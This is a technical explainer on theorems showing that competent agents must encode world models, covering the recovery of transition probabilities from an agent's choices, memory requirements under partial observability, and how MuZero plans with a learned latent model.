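Suppose that when a robot steps forward from a slippery landing, it reaches the kitchen with probability 0.4 and otherwise slides into the hall. An observer who doesn't know this number can give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left first, then step forward from the landing ten times and reach the kitchen at most $r$ times
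- turn right first, then make the same ten attempts and reach the kitchen more than $r$ times.

The robot can always get back to the landing between attempts, and there is no time limit. The first turn does not affect the later odds, so its only role is to commit the robot to one of the alternatives. The number of arrivals in the kitchen follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances of success:

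| $r$ | At most $r$ arrivals | More than $r$ arrivals | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Right |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.37 | Left |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Left |

The observer raises $r$ from zero, sees the robot switch from right to left at $r=4$, and estimates the probability as 4/10. A perfect agent always switches at the median number of arrivals, which is within one of the mean.

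An imperfect agent can switch too early or too late, but only when the two alternatives are nearly equally likely to succeed. If $\delta=0.1$, it can choose the worse one only if that one's chance of success is at least 0.9 times the better one's, which means at least 47%. The switching point therefore can't be far out in either tail of the distribution, and the one-sided Chebyshev inequality turns this into the error bound. Each attempt takes two simple goals, one for stepping forward from the landing and one for where the robot ends up, and the first turn adds one more. A test with $N$ attempts therefore has depth $2N+1$, which is where the 2 in the bound comes from.

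The argument also shows how a false belief can reduce the robot's chance of success. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, but the robot believes it is 0.7. If we let it choose between "at most 16" and "more than 16" arrivals in 25 attempts, it will choose "more than 16", expecting to succeed 68% of the time. It will actually succeed about 5% of the time, whereas "at most 16" would have given it a 95% chance.

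### What the bound leaves open

With 25 attempts the depth is 51. If $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105 for a transition with probability 0.5. This bound is quite loose, because an agent this reliable has to switch at 12 or 13 arrivals, and dividing either number by 25 gives an estimate that is off by only 0.02. Greater depth can make up for unreliability, so an agent with $\delta=0.9$, which may have only a tenth of the best possible chance, gets the same guarantee at depth 451.

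For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.021, or about twice the probability, so a model in which the transition never happens would satisfy it. The tests with 25 attempts would not expose that mistake either, since even a perfect agent makes the same choices for every probability below about 0.027. The DeepMind researchers conclude that agents with a limited depth or a nonzero failure rate may not have to learn rare transitions.

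Other goals of the same depth can be more revealing. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of falling into the cellar, and the house also contains a fair coin. We could let the robot choose between trying once to fall into the cellar and trying to toss seven heads in a row, which has a 0.78% chance. A robot that thinks the fall is impossible will choose the coin, which gives it a failure rate of 22% relative to the better choice. Whether an agent can ignore a rare event and still perform well therefore depends on the alternatives in its goals.

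The test goals can also be simpler. The original proof uses goals with a huge number of alternative sequences, one for each order in which the successes and failures can occur. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses just two sequences at a time, a run of successes and a run of failures. The robot on the landing should prefer three failures in a row (0.216) to two successes in a row (0.16), but it should prefer two successes to four failures (0.13). From these two choices, we can infer that the probability of success is between 0.38 and 0.43. Cifuentes proves that if $\delta$ is below one half, the error with such goals shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the original bound.

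### Goals that end after one step

*General agents contain world models* also covers agents whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limits on any single transition probability. It only has to know which action is most likely to reach each set of target states. In a world where all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1.

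This agent still knows a little about its world. If it turns left when we ask it to reach the kitchen, left must be at least as likely as right to lead there.

With immediate goals, an agent only compares different actions. The two-part goals above make it choose between outcomes of the same action, because its first move picks an outcome and it takes the tested action later. One attempt, at depth 3, is enough to show whether a transition is more likely than not. Deeper goals make the estimate more precise.

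### The experiment

The DeepMind researchers tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. They used a simpler version of the method, based on runs of successes and failures, that had access only to each agent's policy.

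| Training steps | Mean error, depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's worst-case bound guaranteed nothing. The method worked anyway, because the agents did well on average. (Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem for average regret.)

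However, each agent planned with an explicit model that it had learned from its training data. After 10,000 random steps, an agent would have tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Its estimate of a transition probability of 20% would be off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error that remained at depth 600. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would have one.

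### Why no detail is irrelevant

The theorem is consistent with value equivalence. A delivery robot can plan perfectly with a model that omits the vase because it has only one reward, whereas the theorem's goals cover every combination of state, action and next state. If the state records whether the vase is intact, some of those goals are about how often the vase breaks when the robot walks past, so the robot has to know this to do well. A spanning set of rewards has the same effect, but in the theorem the observer sees the agent's choices instead of its values.

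The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it must be possible to replace a broken vase. If breakages are permanent, the theorem does not apply. It therefore gives no guarantee about irreversible actions, which are the ones an agent most needs to predict in advance.

An agent with a single task is at the other extreme. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much its policy reveals about the environment. They assume that all transition tables are equally likely before the policy is known, and that the policy is deterministic and optimal for one reward. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, learning the policy provides exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, for any reward that is not the same in every state.

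The proof relies on symmetry. If we swap the effects of two actions in some state, a world where one policy is best becomes a world where another policy is best. Each of the $m^n$ possible policies is therefore best in an equal share of worlds, and learning which one is best rules out the worlds in every other share. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the best policy gives about 46 bits of information about the world, while the transition table has 1,900 free numbers.

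Harwood and colleagues measure information without reconstructing any probabilities, although Nayebi cites their paper alongside work that recovers explicit models. An instruction to turn left at a fork with two exits carries one bit of information about the house. That bit rules out half of the possible worlds, but the robot can't learn from it where the left turn leads.

### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

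The DeepMind researchers conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is true in the sense that the policy of any agent that meets the theorem's conditions must contain accurate information about its environment. But "model-free" usually describes how an agent is built or trained. The Sokoban networks learned through model-free reinforcement learning and still ended up with part of a transition model. The theorem allows for general agents to be trained in a similar way, and implies only that an observer will be able to extract a model from their policies.

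An agent can contain this information without planning with it, so the theorem is also little reason for engineers to build in an explicit model. *General agents contain world models* mentions several other possible reasons, including learning from less data and making agents easier to inspect.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes the agent is competent at goals designed to test each transition. Each goal tests the agent's judgment of one probability. Cifuentes points out that because the goals have no time limit, the agent could wander at random after its first move and still have the best possible chance of success. It only has to work out which alternative is more likely. A robot that cooks, cleans and delivers parcels well may never have needed to judge whether it would slip more than 12 times in 25 attempts. If it judges such probabilities badly, we can't use the theorem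 to infer anything about what it has learned from its other work.

The researchers can reply that the proof needs only a small part of the full set of goals. For the environment with 20 states, it needs 50,000 goals, one for each of 25 thresholds on each of the 2,000 possible transitions. They also expect that many other sets of simple tasks would be enough. Letcher and colleagues' results partly support this, because they recovered accurate models from agents trained on ordinary rewards. But they used the agents' numerical values, and Batra's results show that choices alone can be consistent with many models, however many tasks with state rewards the agent is good at.

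### Checking one transition at a time

Real agents are unlikely to be reliable on every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that a memoryless agent, which chooses its action from the current state and the goal alone, cannot be reliable on every goal unless it is optimal. If it is suboptimal on some goal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a deeper goal on which it exceeds that rate.

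The proof repeats a goal on which the agent falls short. Suppose a robot has 95% of the best possible chance of completing some errand. If it has to complete the errand 14 times in a row, returning to its starting point each time, it has less than half of the best possible chance of succeeding. If it has to complete the errand 45 times, it has less than a tenth.

This makes it hard to tighten the 2025 bound just by testing deeper goals. The bound depends on $(n-1)(1-\delta)$. If $1-\delta$ shrinks geometrically while $n$ grows steadily, the product eventually falls and the guarantee gets worse. However, the result does not cover agents with memory, which could learn from a failed attempt or behave differently on the next one. Many composite goals require memory. For example, an agent needs it to visit the kitchen, then the study, then the kitchen again.

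Lu and colleagues therefore give up on competence everywhere and certify transitions individually. Their test goals ask the agent to choose between exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ successes in $N$ attempts. If its failure rate on the goals for one transition is at most $\delta$, with $\delta$ below one half, the error for that transition is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P).$$

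With 25 attempts and $\delta=0.1$, this bound is 0.055 for a transition with probability 0.5, about half the 2025 bound. For a transition with probability 0.01, it is 0.025, slightly worse than the 2025 bound. The second term does not shrink with more attempts, so the new bound is better only for reliable agents and moderate depths.

To certify a transition, the algorithm finds the range of probabilities that the agent's choices imply and checks whether the true probability lies inside it, so it needs the true probability as an input. Lu and colleagues respond that a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements can often supply it, and that the estimate comes only from the agent's behaviour. They also prove that some outside check is necessary. If an agent is incompetent on a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model in which its behaviour looks competent. For example, if we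 assumed that the robot with the false belief was reliable, we would conclude from its choices that the probability was 0.7.

An observer can therefore use the method to audit an agent against known facts, but not to discover unknown ones. In the tests, certified transitions had much lower errors than uncertified ones, partly because a transition is certified only if the agent's choices agree with the true value.

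Lu and colleagues' experiment in a maze with 625 positions better illustrates the use of certification. The agent usually took a near-optimal route to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at uncertified ones. These agents also planned with explicit models learned from limited data, so the certificates showed where those models were reliable.

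### Modelling only what the agent can do

An agent may also have no reason to learn about actions it cannot carry out properly. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, consider agents that choose among short skills, such as picking up a block. A skill is an affordance in a given state if it is likely to have its intended result there. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block but not when it is across the room.

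Their theorem recovers a partial model that covers only affordances. If an agent plans well with these skills, its policy determines approximately what each skill does in the states that afford it. The theorem doesn't require the agent to know what happens when it reaches for a block across the room.

It also allows the agent to fail badly on a few tasks. Suppose the tasks have depth 51 and the agent's chance of success is more than 0.1 below the best possible on fewer than 1% of them. There is then at most about a 2% chance that a recovered transition probability is off by more than 0.13. This bound assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, which seems unlikely. A robot that estimates a transition probability as 0.7 when it is really 0.5 will fail on a group of related tasks, because they all depend on that estimate.

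Khetarpal and colleagues also tried partial models on simulated block-moving tasks, using a language model to predict what each skill would do. One planner considered all the skills, and another only those that the language model judged to be affordances. With three blocks, the first planner used all four of its simulated searches without finding a reward. The second needed 2.75 searches on average and completed the task in five steps. These averages come from only four runs, and the experiment tests whether partial models save effort, not whether competent agents must have them. Leaving things out is also risky, since in a separate test with a perfect simulator, a planner with a small search budget failed badly when its list of affordances was wrong.

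### When the environment changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a related theorem in which the goal stays fixed and the environment changes instead. The environment is a set of variables connected by cause and effect, and the changes are interventions, which alter variables from outside. If an agent has low regret under a large enough set of interventions, its policies determine an approximate causal model, including both the probabilities and which variables affect which. For small regrets, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret. An optimal agent's policies determine the model exactly, except in rare environments whose probabilities happen to hide a causal link.

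The proof again uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a robot must decide whether to fit rubber wheels before setting out, and the wheels are worth fitting only if the floor is more likely wet than dry. The floor is normally wet 20% of the time, but an observer doesn't know this. The observer tells the robot that somebody will soak the floor with probability $q$ and otherwise leave it alone. The floor is then wet with probability $q+0.2(1-q)$, which reaches one half at $q=0.375$. If the robot starts fitting the wheels at that value of $q$, the observer can solve for the 20%.

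Interventions also reveal the direction of cause and effect. Suppose the robot can see a warning sign that the cleaners put out when the floor is wet. If a prankster starts putting out signs at random, the robot should ignore them. If a burst pipe makes the floor wet more often, the sign is still informative as long as the cleaners keep responding to wet floors. A robot that behaves correctly in both cases must be able to tell that wet floors cause signs and not the reverse.

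This theorem is narrower than the 2025 one in other respects. It covers only decisions that do not influence the variables that determine the agent's success, such as fitting rubber wheels, which does not make the floor wet or dry. That includes prediction and classification but excludes MDPs, where the agent's actions change the state. The causal model also contains only variables that affect the agent's success, directly or indirectly. If the vase does not affect the robot's success, the robot can still leave it out of its model, however many changes it has to adapt to.

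Adapting to a changed environment can require knowledge that adapting to a new goal does not. *General agents contain world models* gives the example of two variables that change together within a single time step. A transition table might record that a sign and a wet floor tend to appear together, without recording which causes the other. A robot with this table can plan for any goal in the unchanged house, but the table is not enough for it to work out what to do if a prankster interferes with the sign or the floor.

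Neither theorem implies that an agent must know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Nayebi proves that even an exact transition table generally doesn't determine this. Suppose the vase breaks half the time on each route, and the robot goes left and breaks it. Going right would not have saved the vase if the wind always breaks it on both routes or on neither, but would have saved it if the wind always breaks it on exactly one. The transition table is the same in both cases, and so is the robot's chance of achieving any goal, because it can take only one route at a time.

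## What must an agent remember about its past?

Most of the theorems so far assume that an agent sees the full state of its world, which contains everything it needs to choose an action. A robot with a camera sees much less. Suppose a customer is waiting behind one of two doors at the end of a corridor, and a lamp in the hall shows green for the left door and red for the right. By the time the robot reaches the doors, it can no longer see the lamp. If the two colours are equally common, a robot that acts only on what it currently sees will pick the correct door half the time, while a robot that remembers one bit, the lamp's colour, will always pick it.

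The standard model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but does not see the state itself. The agent's policy can use the whole history of observations and actions. But the history grows with every step, so an agent with limited memory needs a summary of it.

### Summaries that lose nothing

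A summary of the history is a sufficient statistic for some target, such as the next reward, if you can predict the target as well from the summary as from the full history. The full history is trivially sufficient. A sufficient statistic is minimal if you can compute it from any other sufficient statistic, so it contains no information beyond what you need to predict the target.

Wang and Dai (2026), in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, prove that the probability distribution of the target, given everything observed, is always sufficient and minimal. Their paper is about communication, but the same mathematics applies to memory. Two histories can share a memory if and only if they lead to the same prediction. The distribution is minimal in information but not necessarily in storage space, since a probability with many decimal places can take up more room than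 the colour the agent calculated it from.

Suppose the robot passes several lamps, each independently showing the correct colour 80% of the time. After one green lamp, the customer is behind the left-hand door with probability 0.8. After two greens the probability is 0.94, and after one green and one red it is back to 0.5. A red cancels a green in whatever order they appear, so the robot only needs to remember how many more greens than reds it has seen. The 1,024 possible histories of ten lamps therefore lead to only 11 different predictions.

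These probabilities are an example of a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state given the history. A belief state is enough to predict future observations and rewards under any sequence of actions. The agent can update it from the latest action and observation using Bayes' rule, but this requires the world's transition and observation probabilities. An agent that is still learning how its world works therefore can't compute a belief state, as Sinha and Mahajan (2024) point out in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. A belief state can also contain more than the agent needs. If one hidden variable is the colour of a vase in a sealed cupboard, the belief state includes probabilities for that colour even if it will never affect anything the robot sees or earns.

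A predictive state consists of the probabilities of future observations under possible action sequences, such as the chance of seeing a customer if the robot drives to the end of the corridor and opens the left-hand door. It doesn't use hidden variables. It is sufficient for predicting observations, but not necessarily rewards, because two histories could lead to different rewards without any difference in what the agent observes.

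Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for the entire future. The idea comes from computational mechanics, a field that studies how processes store information. Crutchfield and Young introduced it in 1989, and Shalizi and Crutchfield developed it in 2001. Causal states are the minimal summary of the past for forecasting a process that nobody controls, so the original theory does not include an agent's actions.

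It matters that causal states cover the entire future. While the robot is in the corridor, its next observation will be more corridor, whatever colour the lamp was. A minimal summary for predicting only the next observation would therefore drop the colour, and the robot could not recover it when it needed to predict what was behind the doors. Wang and Dai show that an agent can always update a full-future summary from its previous value and the new observation, but cannot always do so for a summary that predicts only a fixed number of steps ahead.

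### What planning needs

A planner needs to predict rewards, but it may not need to predict everything it will see. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, call a summary $z$ of the history $h$ an information state if it meets two conditions for every action $a$:

$$\mathbb E[r\mid h,a]=\mathbb E[r\mid z,a]\quad\text{and}\quad P(z'\mid h,a)=P(z'\mid z,a),$$

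where $z'$ is the summary's next value. In other words, the summary must be enough to predict the reward and its own next value. (Bisimulation places similar conditions on states.) A planner can then treat $z$ as the state of an ordinary MDP, and the policy it finds is as good as any that uses the whole history.

Belief states meet both conditions, but a much smaller summary sometimes does too. Suppose the robot always sees its position, its reward depends only on its position and action, and a television in the hall plays a film that has no effect on the robot. With 7 positions and 1,000 frames, the robot may have to distinguish 7,000 combinations to predict its next observation, but only the 7 positions to choose its actions. If the next frame also depends on earlier scenes, the robot must remember those scenes to predict what it will see, but it still needs no memory to choose its actions.

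Subramanian and colleagues also describe a machine whose wear an operator can see only by paying to inspect it. The machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then form an information state. The operator can track both without knowing how quickly the machine wears out, but would need that rate to calculate a belief state.

Even an information state can contain more than an agent needs to act well. Suppose the robot passes three of the unreliable lamps before it chooses a door. The left-hand door is correct with probability 0.98 after three greens and 0.8 after two greens and a red. An information state must distinguish these cases because their expected rewards differ, but the robot should turn left in both. At the doors, it only needs to know which colour was more common. After two lamps, it needs to know whether it has seen two greens, two reds or one of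 each, because a third lamp can settle a tie but can't overturn a lead of two.

### Imperfect summaries

A learned summary will rarely meet the conditions exactly. Suppose that, for every history and action, it predicts the expected reward to within $\varepsilon$, and that its predicted probabilities for its own next value differ from the true ones by a total of at most $\delta$. Subramanian and colleagues' results imply that an agent that plans with this summary loses at most

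$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. For state abstraction, this improves on the bound from Abel and colleagues by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10. If the reward predictions are within 0.01 and the predictions of the summary's next value put 1% of the probability in the wrong place, then $\delta=0.02$ and the bound is $0.2+1.8=2$. The 1.8 comes from predicting the summary's next value, where an error can affect every later reward. The bound is a worst case, so one rare history with bad predictions can make it useless. Its practical advantage is that an agent can train its summary to reduce both errors using data alone, without knowing the world's hidden states.

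A simpler approach is to keep the last few observations. If the robot keeps three and the corridor is longer than that, it will have forgotten the lamp by the time it reaches the doors. An agent whose memory falls short can sometimes do better by acting at random. In an example from Cifuentes, two places look identical, and an agent has to take one action in the first and a different action in the second to reach its goal. An agent with no memory that always responds to the same view in the same way never arrives, but one that tosses a coin each time eventually does. If a wrong action leaves the agent where it is, the coin-tosser takes four steps on average, while an agent that remembers whether it has already moved takes two.

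Sinha and Mahajan give a similar case in which an agent with no observations does best by choosing between its two actions at random, taking one of them about 39% of the time. An agent with a true information state never needs to randomize, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

### Turning predictions into bets

The results so far show that certain summaries are enough for good decisions, but not that an agent needs them. Nayebi proves selection theorems for POMDPs by turning predictions into bets. A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of possible observations, such as driving to the end of the corridor and opening the left-hand door, then seeing a customer. The agent bets on whether its observations will fall in that set, then carries out the actions, and succeeds if the bet was correct. The bet has no effect on the world.

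Let $p$ be the probability that the observations fall in the set, and call $m=|p-\tfrac12|$ the margin. The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12+m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12-m$. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability $w$ therefore gives up $2mw$, and its normalised regret is

$$\frac{2mw}{\tfrac12+m}=w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

After one green lamp, $p=0.8$ and $m=0.3$, so the fraction on the right is 0.75. If the robot bets against the left-hand door 20% of the time, its regret is 15%.

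Low regret therefore limits how often an agent can bet wrongly, except when the bet is close to a coin flip. This holds even if regret is low only on average. If an agent's average regret is 3% and half of its bets have a margin of at least 0.3, it makes the worse bet on those at most 8% of the time. The result covers agents that fail badly on some bets or choose at random, while *General agents contain world models* covers neither.

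Nayebi's version of the 2025 theorem for fully observed worlds uses the same argument. With $n$ attempts at each transition, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the other is proportional to the average regret, so more attempts don't reduce it.

### Why yes-or-no bets hide the probabilities

Under partial observability, an agent's bets may not reveal what it expects to see, even if it bets perfectly. For example, two buildings each have a door at the end of a dark corridor. The door never moves, and it is open with probability 0.6 in one building and 0.9 in the other. In both buildings, the best policy is to bet "yes" whenever an open door would satisfy the test and "no" otherwise. A perfect agent therefore makes the same bets in both, although its chances of winning differ.

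An observer can recover the probability by offering the agent a choice between the original bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. In the building where the door is open with probability 0.6, a perfect agent prefers betting that the door is open over the six worst lotteries. In the other building, it prefers the bet over nine of them. Dividing these counts by ten gives 0.6 and 0.9.

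With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most

$$2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 1%, the limit rises to 0.15, and adding more lotteries can lower it only to 0.14. Low regret is weak evidence about choices between nearly equal chances, because a wrong choice there adds almost no regret.

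This method recovers one probability at a time. Nayebi shows that an observer can also approximately recover the rules by which the predictive state changes, if those rules are linear and a small set of tests determines all the others.

### The cost of merging two pasts

Bets can also show that an agent must remember something. If the robot's memory is the same after a green lamp as after a red one, it bets on the left-hand door with the same probability $q$ in both cases. It bets wrongly with probability $1-q$ after green and $q$ after red, so the average of these is one half for any $q$.

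Nayebi's no-aliasing theorem generalises this argument. ("Aliasing" means giving two different histories the same memory.) Take pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and draw a test for each pair. Let $A$ be the share of draws in which the agent's memory merges the two histories even though they call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least $m_0$. Then

$$\text{average regret}\ \ge\ \frac A2\cdot\frac{4m_0}{1+2m_0}.$$

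For a lamp that is correct 80% of the time, $m_0=0.3$. If every test is about the customer and the robot always forgets the lamp, $A=1$ and the bound is 0.375. The bound is exact here because the forgetful robot wins half its bets while the best possible robot wins 80%, and $1-0.5/0.8=0.375$. If only one test in ten depends on the lamp, the bound falls to 0.0375, so a robot with an average regret of 3% on those tests must still remember the lamp.

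Nayebi draws three further conclusions from this theorem:

- If the tests fall into separate groups, the memory must keep the distinctions that matter in each group. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, although the theorem does not show that the agent stores each group's information in a separate place.
- If the correct bet depends on which of several hidden conditions holds, the memory must keep track of the condition. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions, but makes no claim that the agent feels anything.
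- If two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests and neither keeps any unnecessary distinctions, their memories must be the same up to relabelling. The assumption about unnecessary distinctions is important here, because low regret never forces an agent to forget.

### Worlds that look the same

People usually judge agents by the goals they achieve rather than by their bets. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related theorem about ordinary goals. In their setup, an agent is in one of several possible worlds, or domains, without being told which. Two of the domains share a state where every good action in one is bad in the other.

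Suppose that in both domains any near-optimal policy is in this state at step $t$ with probability at least $\rho$, and that a bad action there costs at least $\Delta$. If the agent's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in each domain, its chance of taking a bad action there is at most

$$\eta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^t\,\Delta}.$$

The agent chooses its action from its memory and its goal, so its memory must usually differ between the domains. Yamin and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the two distributions of memories is at least $1-2\eta$. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, if $\rho=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, $t=3$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, then $\eta$ is about 0.14 and the distance is at least 0.73. If the domains are equally likely, someone who saw only the agent's memory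 could identify the domain at least 86% of the time.

The theorem doesn't require an agent to remember differences that never change what it should do. If the robot slips more often in one house than in another because of a thick carpet, but the same turns are best in both, the robot can treat the houses as the same. Even if the best actions differ, one memory may be enough if some action is good enough in both houses.

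Yamin and colleagues illustrated this with ForkWorld, a grid in which a corridor forks into one arm going up and another going down. The agent knows which end it has to reach, but in half of the domains the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory can reach the correct end at most half the time. The researchers trained each type of agent eight times and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the domain from the agent's internal activity at the fork.

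| Agent | Reached the correct end | Domain identified after the first visit to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% |
| Last three steps, including actions | 88% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, positions only | 75% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, positions and actions | 78% | 100% |
| No memory, but told the domain | 100% | – |

The agent without memory did worse than guessing because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. The differences between the three agents with memory are within the noise. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next. One that received the domain label also reached the correct end only 78% of the time, so the recurrent agents' failures probably came more from training than from missing information.

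On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any of the agents, because nothing in the corridor reveals whether the controls are swapped. To find out, an agent has to try one arm and see which way it moves. No agent in ForkWorld can therefore meet the theorem's condition, which compares an agent with one that knows the domain from the start. The experiment illustrates the theorem's main idea but doesn't directly test it.

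Yamin and colleagues also prove that an observer can approximately recover the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory, but only if the memory is good enough to estimate the values of extra goals that test one-step predictions. Choosing the correct arm doesn't require a memory that good. In ForkWorld, they trained a decoder to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its memory and action. Always guessing the most common outcome was wrong 46% of the time. The decoder was wrong 17% of the time with the position-only recurrent network, but did no better than this baseline with the memoryless agent.

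### Agents that act at random

Cifuentes shows that even an agent that randomises must learn the transition probabilities if it has to do well on the same kinds of multi-step goals as in the 2025 theorem. The result requires the agent's failure rate $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two alternatives in each goal would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

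For a test with $n$ attempts, the error in the recovered probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

With 25 attempts, $\delta=0.1$ and $P=0.5$, this comes to 0.19, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent. Randomising weakens the guarantee, but the error still shrinks to zero as the number of attempts grows.

Cifuentes extends this result to partially observable worlds, including ones where every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The agent needs no memory of what it has seen, since it can wander at random after its first move. The result therefore shows that the agent must know how its world works, but not that it must keep track of where it is. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal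 agent in a world where everything looks the same would not even need to know the transition probabilities.

Neither Nayebi's theorems nor those of Yamin and colleagues require an agent to remember distinctions that its tasks never test. But a robot that forgot a broken vase it had passed would have to go back and look again if it were later given a task about the vase.

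## How does MuZero plan without predicting what it will see?

MuZero is a DeepMind program that chooses its moves by searching through possible futures, but it never predicts a board position or a screen image. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict only rewards, values and the actions that a search would recommend. MuZero searches in much the same way as its predecessor, AlphaZero, but it has to learn a substitute for the rules of the game, which AlphaZero's programmers supplied.

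The substitute consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k).$$

The representation function $h$ turns recent observations into an internal code called a latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ estimates a latent state's value and gives each action a probability. MuZero is a latent model, meaning that it predicts the next latent state instead of the next observation.

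AlphaZero's simulator computed the next position, listed the legal moves and recognised the end of the game. MuZero uses a list of legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the search, it relies on $f$ having learned to give very little probability to moves that never occur. The search can continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

### One decision

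Suppose the delivery robot is at the fork, where the short route on the left is worth 0.81 and the long route on the right is worth 0.73. MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current latent state and follows actions until it reaches one the search has not tried. It then calls $g$ and $f$ once each to add a new latent state, and updates the average value of every action along the path.

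The first time a simulation turns left, $g$ predicts a reward of 0 and $f$ gives the new latent state a value of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left turn is worth $0+0.9\times0.9=0.81$. A later simulation can go one step further and replace $f$'s value of 0.9 with an estimate based on the next latent state.

At each latent state in the tree, the search picks the action with the highest score:

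$$\bar Q_a+C\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+N_a},\qquad C=1.25+\ln\frac{N+19653}{19652}.$$

$\bar Q_a$ is the average value of action $a$ so far, rescaled so that values in the tree lie between 0 and 1. $N_a$ counts the visits to that action, $N$ is the total for all actions in the same latent state, and $p_a$ is the policy prior, the probability $f$ assigned to the action. With the constants Schrittwieser and colleagues used, the factor $C$ rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 simulations.

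The prior directs the search towards promising actions, but its influence on an action fades as visits accumulate. Suppose the robot's prior wrongly gives 0.8 to the right turn and 0.2 to the left, and that the values need no rescaling. An untried action counts as having a value of 0, so once the first simulation has gone right, the search keeps going right. After 16 simulations, the left turn's score reaches 1.00, against 0.97 for the right turn, and the search tries it. The left turn gets about 15 visits in a search of 50 simulations and about 490 in a search of 800.

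MuZero ran 50 simulations per move in Atari video games and 800 in board games. In Atari, it then chose its real action at random in proportion to the visits, favouring the most-visited action more strongly later in training. With 50 simulations, the robot would therefore still usually take the longer route. But MuZero also trains the prior to match the visit shares, so the left turn's prior probability moves from 20% towards 30%, and the next search starts from a better guess.

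### One training update

MuZero stores its past games and trains on short stretches of them. Suppose the robot once took the short route. A training update encodes only the observation at the fork, then applies $g$ three times with the actions the robot really took. It compares the predictions with what happened:

| Applications of $g$ | Real position | Reward target | Value target |
|---|---|---|---|
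| 0 | Fork | – | 0.81 |
| 1 | Two steps from the door | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | One step from the door | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Door | 1 | 0 |

There is also a policy target at each position, which is the share of visits each action received when MuZero searched there. The full loss over $K$ unrolled steps is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]+c\|\theta\|^2,$$

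where $u$, $z$ and $\pi$ are the reward, value and policy targets, and the last term discourages large network weights $\theta$. Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K=5$. In Atari, the value target adds up the next ten real rewards and then uses the search's own estimate for the rest. In board games it is the final result, and there is no reward loss.

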